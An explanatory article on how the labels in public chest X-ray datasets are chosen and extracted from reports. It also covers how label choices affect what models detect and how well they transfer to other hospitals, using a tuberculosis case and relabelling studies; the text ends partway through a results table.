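# How dataset labels shape what chest X-ray AI detects, and how well it transfers to other clinics

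## Chest X-ray models and the labels they learn from

A chest X-ray model is a program that takes a digital chest radiograph and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Most are neural networks that researchers train on large public collections of radiographs from a handful of hospitals. Each image comes with labels that mark the listed findings as present or absent. Developers hope the models will help in places with few radiologists, but many of those places see different patients and diseases from the hospitals that supplied the images.

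Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CheXpedition* that models built on the large American datasets, for example, had no tuberculosis label, because the disease is uncommon in the hospitals those images came from. It is common elsewhere. About 10.6 million people developed tuberculosis in 2025, according to the World Health Organization figures in Smith's *WHO report* (2026), and 30 countries accounted for 88% of them.

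Suppose a clinic in one of those countries runs such a model on the radiograph of a man who has been coughing for six weeks. The image shows a white patch with a hole in it near the top of the right lung, and a doctor there would immediately suspect tuberculosis. The model returns 0.8 for "lung opacity", 0.7 for "consolidation" and 0.4 for "pneumonia". It returns no score for tuberculosis, so someone has to decide what the 0.7 implies about the disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the consolidation score as a stand-in, since consolidation is one of the most common signs of tuberculosis on a radiograph. This is sensible, but it covers only some of the ways the disease can appear. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* also lists cavities, nodules, swollen lymph nodes and fluid around the lung.

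### Findings and diseases

To make a radiograph, an X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest and a detector on the far side records how much of it arrives. Bone and other dense structures appear white, soft tissue grey and air dark (*Lung Imaging in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*). Healthy lungs look dark because they are mostly air. Where pus, water, blood or tumour replaces the air, the image is paler. Because the image is flat, a rib, the heart and a piece of lung overlap if they lie along the same line of the beam, and part of the lung is hard to see behind the heart.

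A chest X-ray shows findings, which are visible features of the image, as distinct from the diseases that cause them. Consolidation, for example, is a finding in which the air spaces in a region of lung have filled up. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* that the cause can be infection, bleeding or pulmonary oedema (fluid that has leaked into the lung, often because the heart is failing). "Lung opacity" is even vaguer and covers any area of increased density. To get from a finding to a diagnosis, a doctor needs facts that are not in the image, such as a fever, a history of heart disease or the result of a sputum test.

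Label sets, the fixed lists of what a dataset marks as present or absent, mix findings visible on the image with diseases. One common list has 14 entries, including atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung), fracture, consolidation, lung opacity, pneumonia, "support devices" (tubes and pacemakers) and "no finding". The list presents pneumonia as the same kind of entry as a fracture, although pneumonia is a disease and a radiograph alone seldom settles whether a patient has it.

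### One image through a classifier

The usual design is a multi-label classifier, which gives one score per label and lets several labels be positive at once. To process the coughing man's radiograph, software first shrinks it to a standard size. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, used 224 by 224 pixels (about 50,000 brightness values). A neural network then converts those values into a feature vector $v$, a much shorter list of numbers (1,024 in their models) that summarises the patterns in the image. The meaning of each number emerges during training and isn't chosen in advance.

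Every label $k$ has its own list of weights $w_k$, one for each number in the feature vector, and a constant $b_k$. The classifier multiplies, adds up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$p_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot v + b_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Each label has its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, and a patient with both an effusion and a consolidation can score high on both.

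During training the correct labels are known. Write $y_k = 1$ if the dataset marks label $k$ as present and $y_k = 0$ if it marks it as absent. The standard penalty, or loss, for one image is

$$L = -\sum_k m_k \left[\, y_k \ln p_k + (1-y_k)\ln(1-p_k) \,\right]$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the dataset has an entry for label $k$ and 0 if it does not, so that missing labels cost nothing. A score of 0.7 costs 0.36 when the label is positive and 1.20 when it is negative. Training adjusts the weights, and the network that produces the feature vector, in small steps that bring the total loss down.

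It is worth working out what score brings the loss down furthest. Imagine 100 training radiographs so alike that the network gives them all the same feature vector, and suppose that 30 of them carry the label "consolidation". The classifier has to give all 100 the same score $p$, and the average loss is $-0.3 \ln p - 0.7 \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. The score is thus an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that an image $x$ has the label $y$. (A rough one: networks fit their data imperfectly, and some developers weight the loss in ways that stretch the scale.)

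Now suppose that all 100 patients had consolidation, but the hospital's radiologists mentioned it in only 30 reports. The best score is still 0.3. The loss compares the model's scores with the labels, not with the patients' actual condition, so a well-trained model copies whatever rule or habit produced the labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make the same point about brain scans on which radiologists have outlined tumours by hand. A model trained on the outlines learns to reproduce the radiologists' way of drawing them, not the true anatomy. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving a model's outputs names such as "NIH Pneumonia", after the US National Institutes of Health, whose hospital supplied one of the public datasets, so that users would know whose idea of pneumonia the score reflects.

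The model in the opening case has no weights for tuberculosis and no term for it in the loss. Its feature vector may well contain traces of the disease, because a cavity or a pale patch is useful for predicting other labels, but no output identifies them as tuberculosis. Vision-language models are less limited because they learn from images paired with text, usually radiologists' reports. A user can describe any finding in words, and the score is the similarity between the feature vectors of the image and the phrase. Such a test is zero-shot if the model has had no labelled examples of the task. What the model associates with a word still depends on when radiologists chose to write it.

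The model raises an alert when an image's score is above an operating threshold, which someone has to set. Cohen and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the largest gap between the shares of positive and negative images flagged. They point out that the best threshold might be 0.5 on one hospital's images and 0.8 on another's, so a score of 0.79 would be an alert at the first hospital and a negative at the second.

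### Labels from reports and labels from images

A model learns to reproduce its labels, so it matters who assigned them and what that person knew. A report-derived label comes from the written radiology report. The radiologist wrote the report for the colleague treating the patient, often knowing the patient's history. Software called a labeller later searched the text for each item on the list and marked it positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. An image-derived label comes from a reader who looks at the radiograph itself, typically with no report or history, and labels each item on the list.

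Most of the large datasets use labels derived from radiology reports because these are cheap to produce. But the labels also reflect the purpose of the report. A follow-up report may omit a finding that everyone on the ward already knows about, and the labeller may then record the finding as absent. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes this problem. A label can also contain information that the image lacks, which no model could recover from the pixels. For example, a radiologist may write "pneumonia" partly on the basis of a blood test.

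However, image-derived labels are not ground truth. A reader who does not know that the patient has a fever may be unable to tell whether a pale area is infection or oedema, and may label it "lung opacity" instead. A laboratory test of the patient's sputum is a better way to determine whether the patient has tuberculosis than either kind of label. Castro and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It could have changed an image reader's label, but not the laboratory result.

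### Measuring a model against its labels

All the usual measures compare a model's output with a set of labels, which researchers call the reference. Here are invented counts for 1,000 radiographs and the label "pleural effusion".

| | Reference: effusion | Reference: no effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model raises no alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

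Sensitivity is the share of positive images that trigger an alert, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative images that don't trigger one, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. A model with respectable sensitivity and specificity can therefore be wrong in more than half its alerts, and the share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how common the finding is.

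All three figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one positive and one negative image. In 72% of them, the positive image is above the threshold and the negative image below it, which is the right order, and in 2% the order is reversed. In the other 26%, both images fall on the same side and their order depends on their exact scores, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. Fytas and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparing sets of labels because it stays the same when a finding becomes more or less common, as long as the distribution of scores among positive images and among negative images doesn't change. For the same reason, a good AUROC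 doesn't show how many alerts will be correct in a particular clinic.

Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond chance, and is most useful when neither set has a claim to be the truth, as with two radiologists:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The model in the table counts as one of the two readers. The readers agree on 890 images, so $p_o$ is 0.89. One reader marks 17% of images positive and the other 10%, so they would agree 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of the time even if they marked images at random at those rates. That makes $p_e$ 0.764 and kappa 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

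### What can change at a new hospital

Researchers usually test a model externally, on data from an institution that supplied no training data. If the model does worse there, something about the images, the labels or the relation between them has changed. Cohen and colleagues take their terms for these changes from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) draws the same distinctions.

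| | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the mix of images | $p(y \mid x)$ | Most patients lie in bed for a portable X-ray machine; at the training hospital they stood. |
| Prevalence shift | $p(y)$, how common the label is | $p(x \mid y)$, how positive and negative cases look | One patient in 20 has an effusion instead of one in 5. |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$, the label a given image gets | Possibly nothing | Radiologists at one hospital report a thin band of collapse at the base of the lung; at another they leave it out. |

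Covariate shift does the most harm when a model relies on a site cue, a feature that reveals where or how an image was taken, instead of signs of disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of markings from a particular imaging device. If most of the pneumonia cases in the training data came from one machine, its marking predicts the label well until the model moves to a hospital without that machine. Signs of treatment can mislead a model in a similar way. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe pneumothorax images that show a chest drain, which doctors insert only after diagnosis.

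The table's categories overlap, because prevalence shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$. When a disease becomes more common, an ambiguous image becomes more likely to show it, by Bayes' rule. A hazy patch near the top of the lung is more likely to be tuberculosis in Manila than in Boston, even if both cities diagnose it by the same laboratory test. The term "concept shift" is best reserved for cases where the labelling differs, so that the same image would receive another label. None of the three rows covers conditional shift, which surveys such as that of Abdelsamea and colleagues list separately. In conditional shift, a disease looks different in different patients, as tuberculosis often does in people with HIV.

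Under concept shift, a model's results on an external test can get worse even though its output has not changed. Suppose a second hospital, whose radiologists also count very small effusions, relabels the 1,000 radiographs from the earlier example. They mark 60 more images as positive, and the model had raised an alert on 10 of those. Sensitivity drops from 80% to 56% (90 out of 160) with the same images, scores and threshold, while positive predictive value rises from 47% to 53%. Someone who saw only the lower sensitivity might well blame the second hospital's scanners.

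When a model does worse elsewhere, the remedy depends on how much of the loss is due to labels, how much to images and how much to prevalence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that it is not enough to detect that something has shifted. According to Castro and colleagues, a change in the mix of patients may need no correction if the training images were varied enough to cover it. Developers can correct for a change in prevalence if they know the new rate, while differences between scanners call for work on the images. Castro and colleagues see no clear general solution for a change in the labelling rule, and the hospitals may have to relabel at least some of the images.

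## How the public datasets were labelled

The model in the coughing man's clinic returns no score for tuberculosis because the people who built its training dataset left the disease off their list of labels. Most dataset builders describe how they drew up their list in a paper that accompanies the images. These papers are good evidence of what each dataset contains but weaker evidence of the builders' motives, because they often include only a sentence or two on why one finding was listed and another was not.

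Five datasets recur in research on chest X-ray models. The table below combines details from the original papers with two later comparisons, *MetaChest* by Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda (2026) and *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* by Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026). It also lists the share of anteroposterior (AP) views, which is a rough guide to how ill the patients were because staff use this view for patients who can't leave bed. In an AP view the beam enters through the front of the body. In a posteroanterior (PA) view it enters through the back, and the patient usually stands.

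| Dataset | Source of the images | Images | AP share of frontal views | Label set | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, USA, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 40% | 14 findings and diseases | Software, from reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, USA, inpatients and outpatients, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 84% | 14 entries, including "no finding" | Software, from reports |
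| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, USA, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 58% | The CheXpert list | Software, from reports |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | More than 160,000 | 17% | 174 findings, 19 diagnoses | Physicians for 27% of reports, software for the rest |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Vietnam, 2018–2020 | 18,000 | 0% | Findings and diseases, including tuberculosis | Radiologists, from images |

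Three of the five datasets are American. The comparison by Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda includes no datasets from Africa, India or Latin America, although there is at least one from Latin America, Brazil's BRAX.

### How the lists came about

For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) chose eight conditions that radiologists advised were often seen and diagnosed: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, effusion, infiltration, mass, nodule, pneumonia and pneumothorax. They searched the NIH hospital's archive for reports related to these terms, so the terms determined both which images entered the dataset and which labels an image could have. More than three-quarters of the images were labelled "normal", probably because radiologists so often mention a condition to rule it out. The team later added six labels (consolidation, oedema, emphysema, fibrosis, pleural thickening and hernia). The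 only reason they gave was that these were also common, although hernia was labelled on only 227 of the 112,120 images.

At Stanford, a radiologist first reviewed 1,000 reports to see what software could feasibly extract. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) then chose 14 labels based on how often each appeared in the reports and how much it mattered clinically. They took terms from the glossary of the Fleischner Society, a body of chest imaging specialists, where they could. They acknowledged that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis but kept it as a label for images that suggested infection. Judging by the selection criteria, tuberculosis was presumably left out because too few reports mentioned it.

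The builders of MIMIC-CXR then ran the Stanford software on their own reports, so radiographs from Boston have a label set that a team in California chose by reading Californian reports. The MIMIC-CXR patients were probably not all in intensive care, although *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) gives that as the setting. The same paper counts 42% of the frontal images as PA views, which are usually taken with the patient standing, and few patients in intensive care can stand for a radiograph.

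In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) set out to cover everything that radiologists describe in a chest, because they thought the existing label lists were too short. They also separated findings from diagnoses on principle, and doubted that a model with only the image could match doctors on the diagnoses. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their work labelled the rest. Later summaries can omit the neural network's role. Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda, for example, list PadChest's labelling method simply as "physicians".

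VinDr-CXR is the only one of the five datasets whose labels all come from the images. Three radiologists from a group of 17 independently marked each radiograph, as Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues describe. The builders selected the 18,000 images from more than 100,000 studies, so how often a label appears depends on their selection as well as on the hospitals' patients.

VinDr-CXR does include a tuberculosis label, but having a label doesn't guarantee many positive examples. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, pooled 650,982 frontal radiographs from these five datasets and a Vietnamese collection of children's radiographs. In a subsample of 50,000, only 57 had a positive label for tuberculosis and 38 for cavitation, the sign in the coughing man's lung. Researchers also tend to shorten long label lists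 when they use them. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues translated every dataset's labels into the 14 CheXpert entries for their main comparisons, and Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda kept only the 15 most common labels when they merged four datasets. Much of PadChest's extra detail therefore never reaches a model, and the CheXpert list, which suited Stanford, has become something of a common standard.

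### From a report to a label

For ChestX-ray14, software searches for mentions of disease in the report's findings, where the radiologist describes the image, and its impression, which is the closing summary. It discards any mention that the radiologist negated or hedged, so a report that includes "suggesting obstructive lung disease" gets the same label as one that never mentions the disease.

The CheXpert labeller makes finer distinctions but searches only the impression. It applies these rules to each finding:

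- One definite mention makes the label positive, whatever else the impression contains.
- If there is no definite mention, a hedged mention makes the label uncertain.
- If there are only negated mentions, the label is negative.
- If there is no mention, the entry stays blank.

The "no finding" label is positive when none of the other entries, leaving aside tubes and devices, is positive or uncertain.

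An image's labels can depend on which section of the report the software uses. In one sample report from Wang and colleagues, the findings section describes a large metastatic mass in the left lung, "again noted", while the impression is "no significant change". The NIH software found the mass and labelled the image accordingly. Under the CheXpert rules, which use only the impression, the entry for lung lesions would be blank, like all the others, and the image would count as "no finding".

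Researchers usually turn blank entries into negatives before training, but they disagree more about how to handle the many uncertain ones. In the CheXpert training set, 2.4% of studies are labelled positive for pneumonia and 8.3% uncertain. The figures are 6.8% and 12.8% for consolidation, and 15.6% and 15.7% for atelectasis. Counting uncertain labels as positive therefore raises the share of studies with pneumonia from 2.4% to 10.8%. Some uncertain labels come from ambiguous wording rather than doubt about the diagnosis. For example, the labeller marks cardiomegaly as uncertain when a report says "heart size is stable", because the heart could have been normal or enlarged to begin with.

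Irvin and colleagues trained models with several treatments of the uncertain labels and compared them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 0.86 when uncertain labels were counted as positive and 0.81 when they were counted as negative. For consolidation, counting them as positive gave 0.90 and counting them as negative gave 0.93. The confidence intervals overlap, so these differences may be chance, but no single treatment was best for every finding. Practice still varies. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues count uncertain labels as negative, whereas Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues treat them as missing.

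Software also has to match words that mean the same thing, which is difficult for terms such as "infiltration". It is the most common label in ChestX-ray14, on 19,871 images (18%), and among the vaguest. It roughly means that something, which could be pus, fluid or cells, has spread into the lung and made it paler on the image. In another sample report from Wang and colleagues, the radiologist describes an "infiltrate" in the lower left lung under findings and calls it "consolidation/bronchiectasis" in the impression. The word "pneumonia" does not occur, yet the software labelled the image "pneumonia" and "infiltration". It probably filed consolidation under pneumonia, since consolidation was not among the first eight labels. A third sample report shows a plainer mistake. It describes lungs that are "clear without infiltrate or effusion", but the software labelled the image "infiltration",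 even though it had a rule for "without".

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have no "infiltration" label, and ChestX-ray14 has no "lung opacity" label. The same pale patch may be labelled "infiltration" in one dataset and "lung opacity" in another. Anyone merging the datasets must decide whether to combine the two labels, and Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda kept them separate.

### How often each label appears

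Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues translated each dataset's labels into the CheXpert terms and then counted them. A dash means the dataset has no such label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 21% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Cardiomegaly | 20% | 13% | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (heart and central chest) | 3% | 5% | – | – | – |
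| Consolidation | 5% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Oedema | 13% | 27% | 2% | 1% | 1 image |
| Lung opacity | 23% | 47% | – | – | 4% |
| Lung lesion | 3% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Pneumonia | 8% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Pleural effusion | 24% | 43% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Other pleural finding | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Pneumothorax | 5% | 10% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Fracture | 2% | 4% | – | – | under 1% |
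| Support devices | 30% | 58% | – | 2% | – |
| No finding | 33% | 11% | 54% | 33% | 70% |

These are shares of the frontal images that have a definite label. The CheXpert column leaves out a further 33,351 images with at least one of five labels uncertain, so its figures differ slightly from those in the original paper.

Some labels are far more common in one dataset than in another. Atelectasis is labelled on 21% of the images in MIMIC-CXR but 1% of those in VinDr-CXR. Oedema is labelled on 27% of the images in CheXpert but on only one of the 18,000 in VinDr-CXR. The gaps in this table reflect differences in the patients, in what radiologists report, and in how the labels are defined. The dataset papers give only enough information to partly separate these causes.

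### Patients

Many of the patients in CheXpert were clearly ill. Most of their frontal images are AP views, and 58% of the images in the table show a tube, pacemaker or other device. All the VinDr-CXR images are PA views, which suggests that most of its patients could stand. Oedema is therefore unlikely to be equally common in the two groups.

The view can also affect a label directly. The heart looks larger in an AP view than in a PA view. Bustos and colleagues warn against mistaking this effect for cardiomegaly, and they worry that a model trained on few AP examples will do so.

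Age is easier to adjust for than illness. Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, asked how much of the difference between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert comes from the age and sex of the patients. People aged 80 or over account for 16% of the CheXpert records and only 1% of those in ChestX-ray14. Badawy and colleagues used direct standardisation, a routine method in epidemiology. They split both datasets into ten groups by age and sex and calculated

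$$p^{*} = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

where $p_s$ is the frequency of a label in group $s$ of CheXpert and $w_s$ is that group's share of ChestX-ray14. The result, $p^{*}$, is the frequency one would expect in CheXpert if its patients had the same mix of ages and sexes as those in ChestX-ray14.

The adjusted figures in the paper's main results contradict those in its table of confidence intervals.

| Label | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert, unadjusted | CheXpert, adjusted (main results) | CheXpert, adjusted (table of intervals) |
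|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 4.2% | 6.1% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Atelectasis | 10.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Pleural effusion | 11.9% | 40.0% | 31.1% | 39.2% |
| Oedema | 2.1% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.5% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 11.1% |

Badawy and colleagues conclude from the main results that age and sex explain between a quarter and two-fifths of the gaps. With the other figures, age and sex explain only about 3% of the gaps in oedema and effusion, and the gap in atelectasis widens slightly after adjusting for them. It is hard to tell from the paper which set is correct. Either way, most of the difference remains unexplained, including at least two-thirds of the gap in oedema and possibly nearly all of it.

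The remaining difference isn't necessarily due to labelling. The analysis groups a 60-year-old in intensive care with a 60-year-old at an outpatient appointment, and the public files have no measure of how ill either was. The comparison is also of little use for children, because ChestX-ray14 has 5,241 records of patients under 18 and CheXpert has three.

### Reporting habits

The same software labelled CheXpert, from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, so a difference between labellers can't explain why their label frequencies differ. Lung opacity is twice as common at Stanford as in Boston (47% against 23%), but pneumonia is less than half as common (3% against 8%). Part of the explanation may be that Stanford's radiologists often hedged about pneumonia. For every study with a definite mention of it, more than three had only a hedged one, and the table leaves those out. Perhaps the Boston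 radiologists were readier to name the disease, but the frequencies alone can't rule out that more of their patients had it.

The atelectasis gap between MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR is even harder to interpret, because both the patients and the radiologists' tasks differed. Radiologists in Boston were reporting to a ward, while those in Vietnam were working through a list of findings. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require labelling the same images in both ways.

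### Definitions

A few of the differences between datasets clearly come from how the labels were defined. In the table, support devices appear on 30% of MIMIC-CXR images and 2% of PadChest images. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues explain that "pacemaker" was the only PadChest label they could match to this entry, so the 2% leaves out all tubes and catheters. Similarly, "other pleural finding" means only pleural thickening in every dataset except MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

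Labelling software can also change how often each finding is recorded within a single hospital's data. When Wang and colleagues expanded their dataset from eight labels to 14, they also updated the existing labels. The collection grew by about 3%, from 108,948 images to 112,120, but the number labelled with atelectasis rose from 5,789 to 11,535, with effusion from 6,331 to 13,307, and with a nodule from 1,971 to 6,323. The archive and the radiologists were the same, so most of the increase probably comes from the new processing. MIMIC-CXR is a cleaner example because its builders supply two sets of labels for the same images, one from the CheXpert labeller and one from another called NegBio. Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda note that the label distributions differ between the two sets.

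Severity is another source of disagreement, and most datasets don't record it. TAIX-Ray, which the University Hospital in Aachen, Germany, released in April 2026, is an exception. Its radiologists filled in a structured form for each bedside radiograph and graded findings from 0 to 4, with left and right separate where that made sense. The yes-or-no labels count cardiomegaly as present from grade 2, but an effusion, atelectasis, lung opacity or congestion only from grade 3, so a grade 2 effusion is labelled negative. For an older internal collection from the same hospital, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues used a much lower threshold and counted even a "mild" effusion as positive. The two sets of labels therefore disagree about small effusions. Because TAIX-Ray includes the grades, its users can move the threshold. They can also tell which radiologist wrote each report and compare reporting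 habits.

ReXGradient-160K, a broader dataset from May 2025, has images from 79 sites in three American health systems and includes the full report, the institution and the scanner's manufacturer for every study. CheXpert Plus, an expanded release of CheXpert, now includes reports as well. Researchers can search these reports for conditions that the original labels left out, such as tuberculosis, but they will find only the cases that radiologists in American hospitals mentioned.

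## Relabelling studies: reports against images

In a relabelling study, radiologists label a set of cases again from the image, the report or both, and compare the results. Both labels refer to the same radiograph, so a difference between them can't come from sicker patients or another scanner, as it could in a comparison between Boston and Vietnam. The possible causes depend on who assigned each label and what they read.

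| Comparison | What a difference can reflect |
|---|---|
| Software against a radiologist, both using the report | Labeller error |
| Two radiologists, both using only the image | Reader disagreement |
| One radiologist using the report, another using the image | Reader disagreement, deliberate omission, and anything the reporting radiologist knew about the patient |

Most studies focus on comparing labels taken from reports with labels taken from images. This comparison is the hardest to interpret because it mixes several causes of disagreement. The other two comparisons are useful as controls.

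### Earlier audits

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked whether the labelled finding was visible in 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label. Under a permissive rule, anything that could plausibly be the finding counted, while a "clinical" rule was closer to ordinary practice.

| Label | Visible under the permissive rule | Visible under the clinical rule |
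|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema result is a labeller error. In 86% of those images, the software had mistaken subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, for the lung disease. The pneumothorax labels were mostly right about the patient, but 80% of the positive cases already had a chest drain, and the lung often no longer looked collapsed. Among cases without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. For atelectasis, the drop from 80% to 50% comes from one radiologist applying two rules to the same images, so much of the apparent error rate depends on how strict the auditor is. Oakden-Rayner checked only positive labels, so the audit can't measure how often reports leave findings out.

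Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues at Google (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, built models for four findings: pneumothorax, opacity, fracture, and nodule or mass. For testing, panels of three radiologists relabelled 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images and settled their disagreements in anonymous online discussion. The team also used images from the Apollo Hospitals in India. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, report that individual radiologists detected about 79% of the pneumothoraces the panels had identified in ChestX-ray14, but only 52% of those in the Apollo images. They attribute the difference to harder cases in the Apollo images. The chest drains in ChestX-ray14 may also have helped, since a reader who sees a drain knows where to look.

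Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, were the first of these teams to fully or almost fully separate all three comparisons. One group of radiologists labelled 1,000 studies from the images, and another labelled them from the reports. The CheXpert labeller then processed the same reports.

| Label | Positive on the image | Positive in the report, according to radiologists | Positive in the report, according to software |
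|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 726 |
| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 240 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 291 |
| Foreign body or device | 186 | 81 | 131 |

The two groups of radiologists disagreed on whether anything was abnormal in 433 of the 1,000 studies. In 239, the image reader saw an abnormality but the report counted as normal, and in 194 the reverse was true. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the "overwhelming majority" of disagreements to findings that the reporting radiologists deliberately left out because they were not actionable, such as devices, age-related changes in the spine and anything unchanged since the previous radiograph. That explanation rests on two radiologists' review of selected cases, though, and omission can't account for the 194 studies with an abnormality only in the report, or for the surplus of consolidation. The explanation fits devices best,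 since image readers agreed 98% of the time when a report mentioned one, but the reports mentioned only 43% of the devices that image readers marked.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, Stanford, 2021) compared labels from images with labels from reports for 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had labelled the images by majority vote, and another radiologist labelled the impression section of each report. Agreement between the two sets of labels (kappa) was 0.74 for support devices, 0.51 to 0.61 for pleural effusion (depending on how uncertain labels are counted), 0.29 to 0.34 for cardiomegaly, and about zero for an enlarged cardiomediastinum.

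A radiologist then reviewed the disagreements using both the image and the full report. Many came from differences in the labelling instructions. Report readers had to mark only the most specific entry, so a report of oedema left "lung opacity" blank, whereas image readers marked every entry that applied. This probably explains most of the 223 studies with an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image and none in the report. Cardiomegaly was positive only on the image in 101 studies. For these, the reviewer pointed to intensive care, where patients have repeated radiographs and radiologists don't mention the enlarged heart every time.

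Jain and colleagues also trained a language model to predict image labels from the text of the report. Its labels matched those of the image readers better than the report reader's labels did. The gap between text and image must therefore be partly systematic, because a model can't learn to correct random disagreement. Some of the improvement may come only from undoing the rule about specific entries, which a program could do by marking "lung opacity" whenever a report mentions oedema.

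### The Cambridge study

In a July 2026 study, Fytas and colleagues had the same radiologists label both images and reports. Two consultants at Cambridge University Hospitals labelled 650 radiographs from 2019 to 2021 without the reports or any history, and separately labelled the 650 reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Radiologists from the same hospital also labelled 735 cases from MIMIC-CXR, but nobody settled disagreements about those. For the main comparisons on the MIMIC-CXR cases, Fytas and colleagues counted an image as positive if either reader did.

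In the Cambridge cases, 469 of the 794 labels that were positive on the image (59%) were negative in the report. 245 of the 618 labels that were positive in the report (40%) were negative on the image.

Two details in the paper's tables affect how to read the 59%. First, Fytas and colleagues say the totals cover 12 findings, but the image counts for those 12 add up to 673. They reach 794 only if the 121 images labelled "no finding" are included, and the first report reader used that label only 16 times. At least 105 of the 469 mismatches would then be normal images, and without them the share is at most 54%. Second, a report counted as "negative" for a finding usually doesn't mention it. For atelectasis, the first report reader marked 58 reports as positive and two as explicitly ruling it out, while the other 590 didn't mention it.

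To measure agreement, Fytas and colleagues used a weighted kappa with three levels (negative, uncertain and positive):

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases at level $i$ in one source and level $j$ in the other, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between positive and uncertain.

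| Finding | Cambridge: two image readers | Cambridge: two report readers | Cambridge: image against report | MIMIC-CXR: two image readers | MIMIC-CXR: image against findings section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
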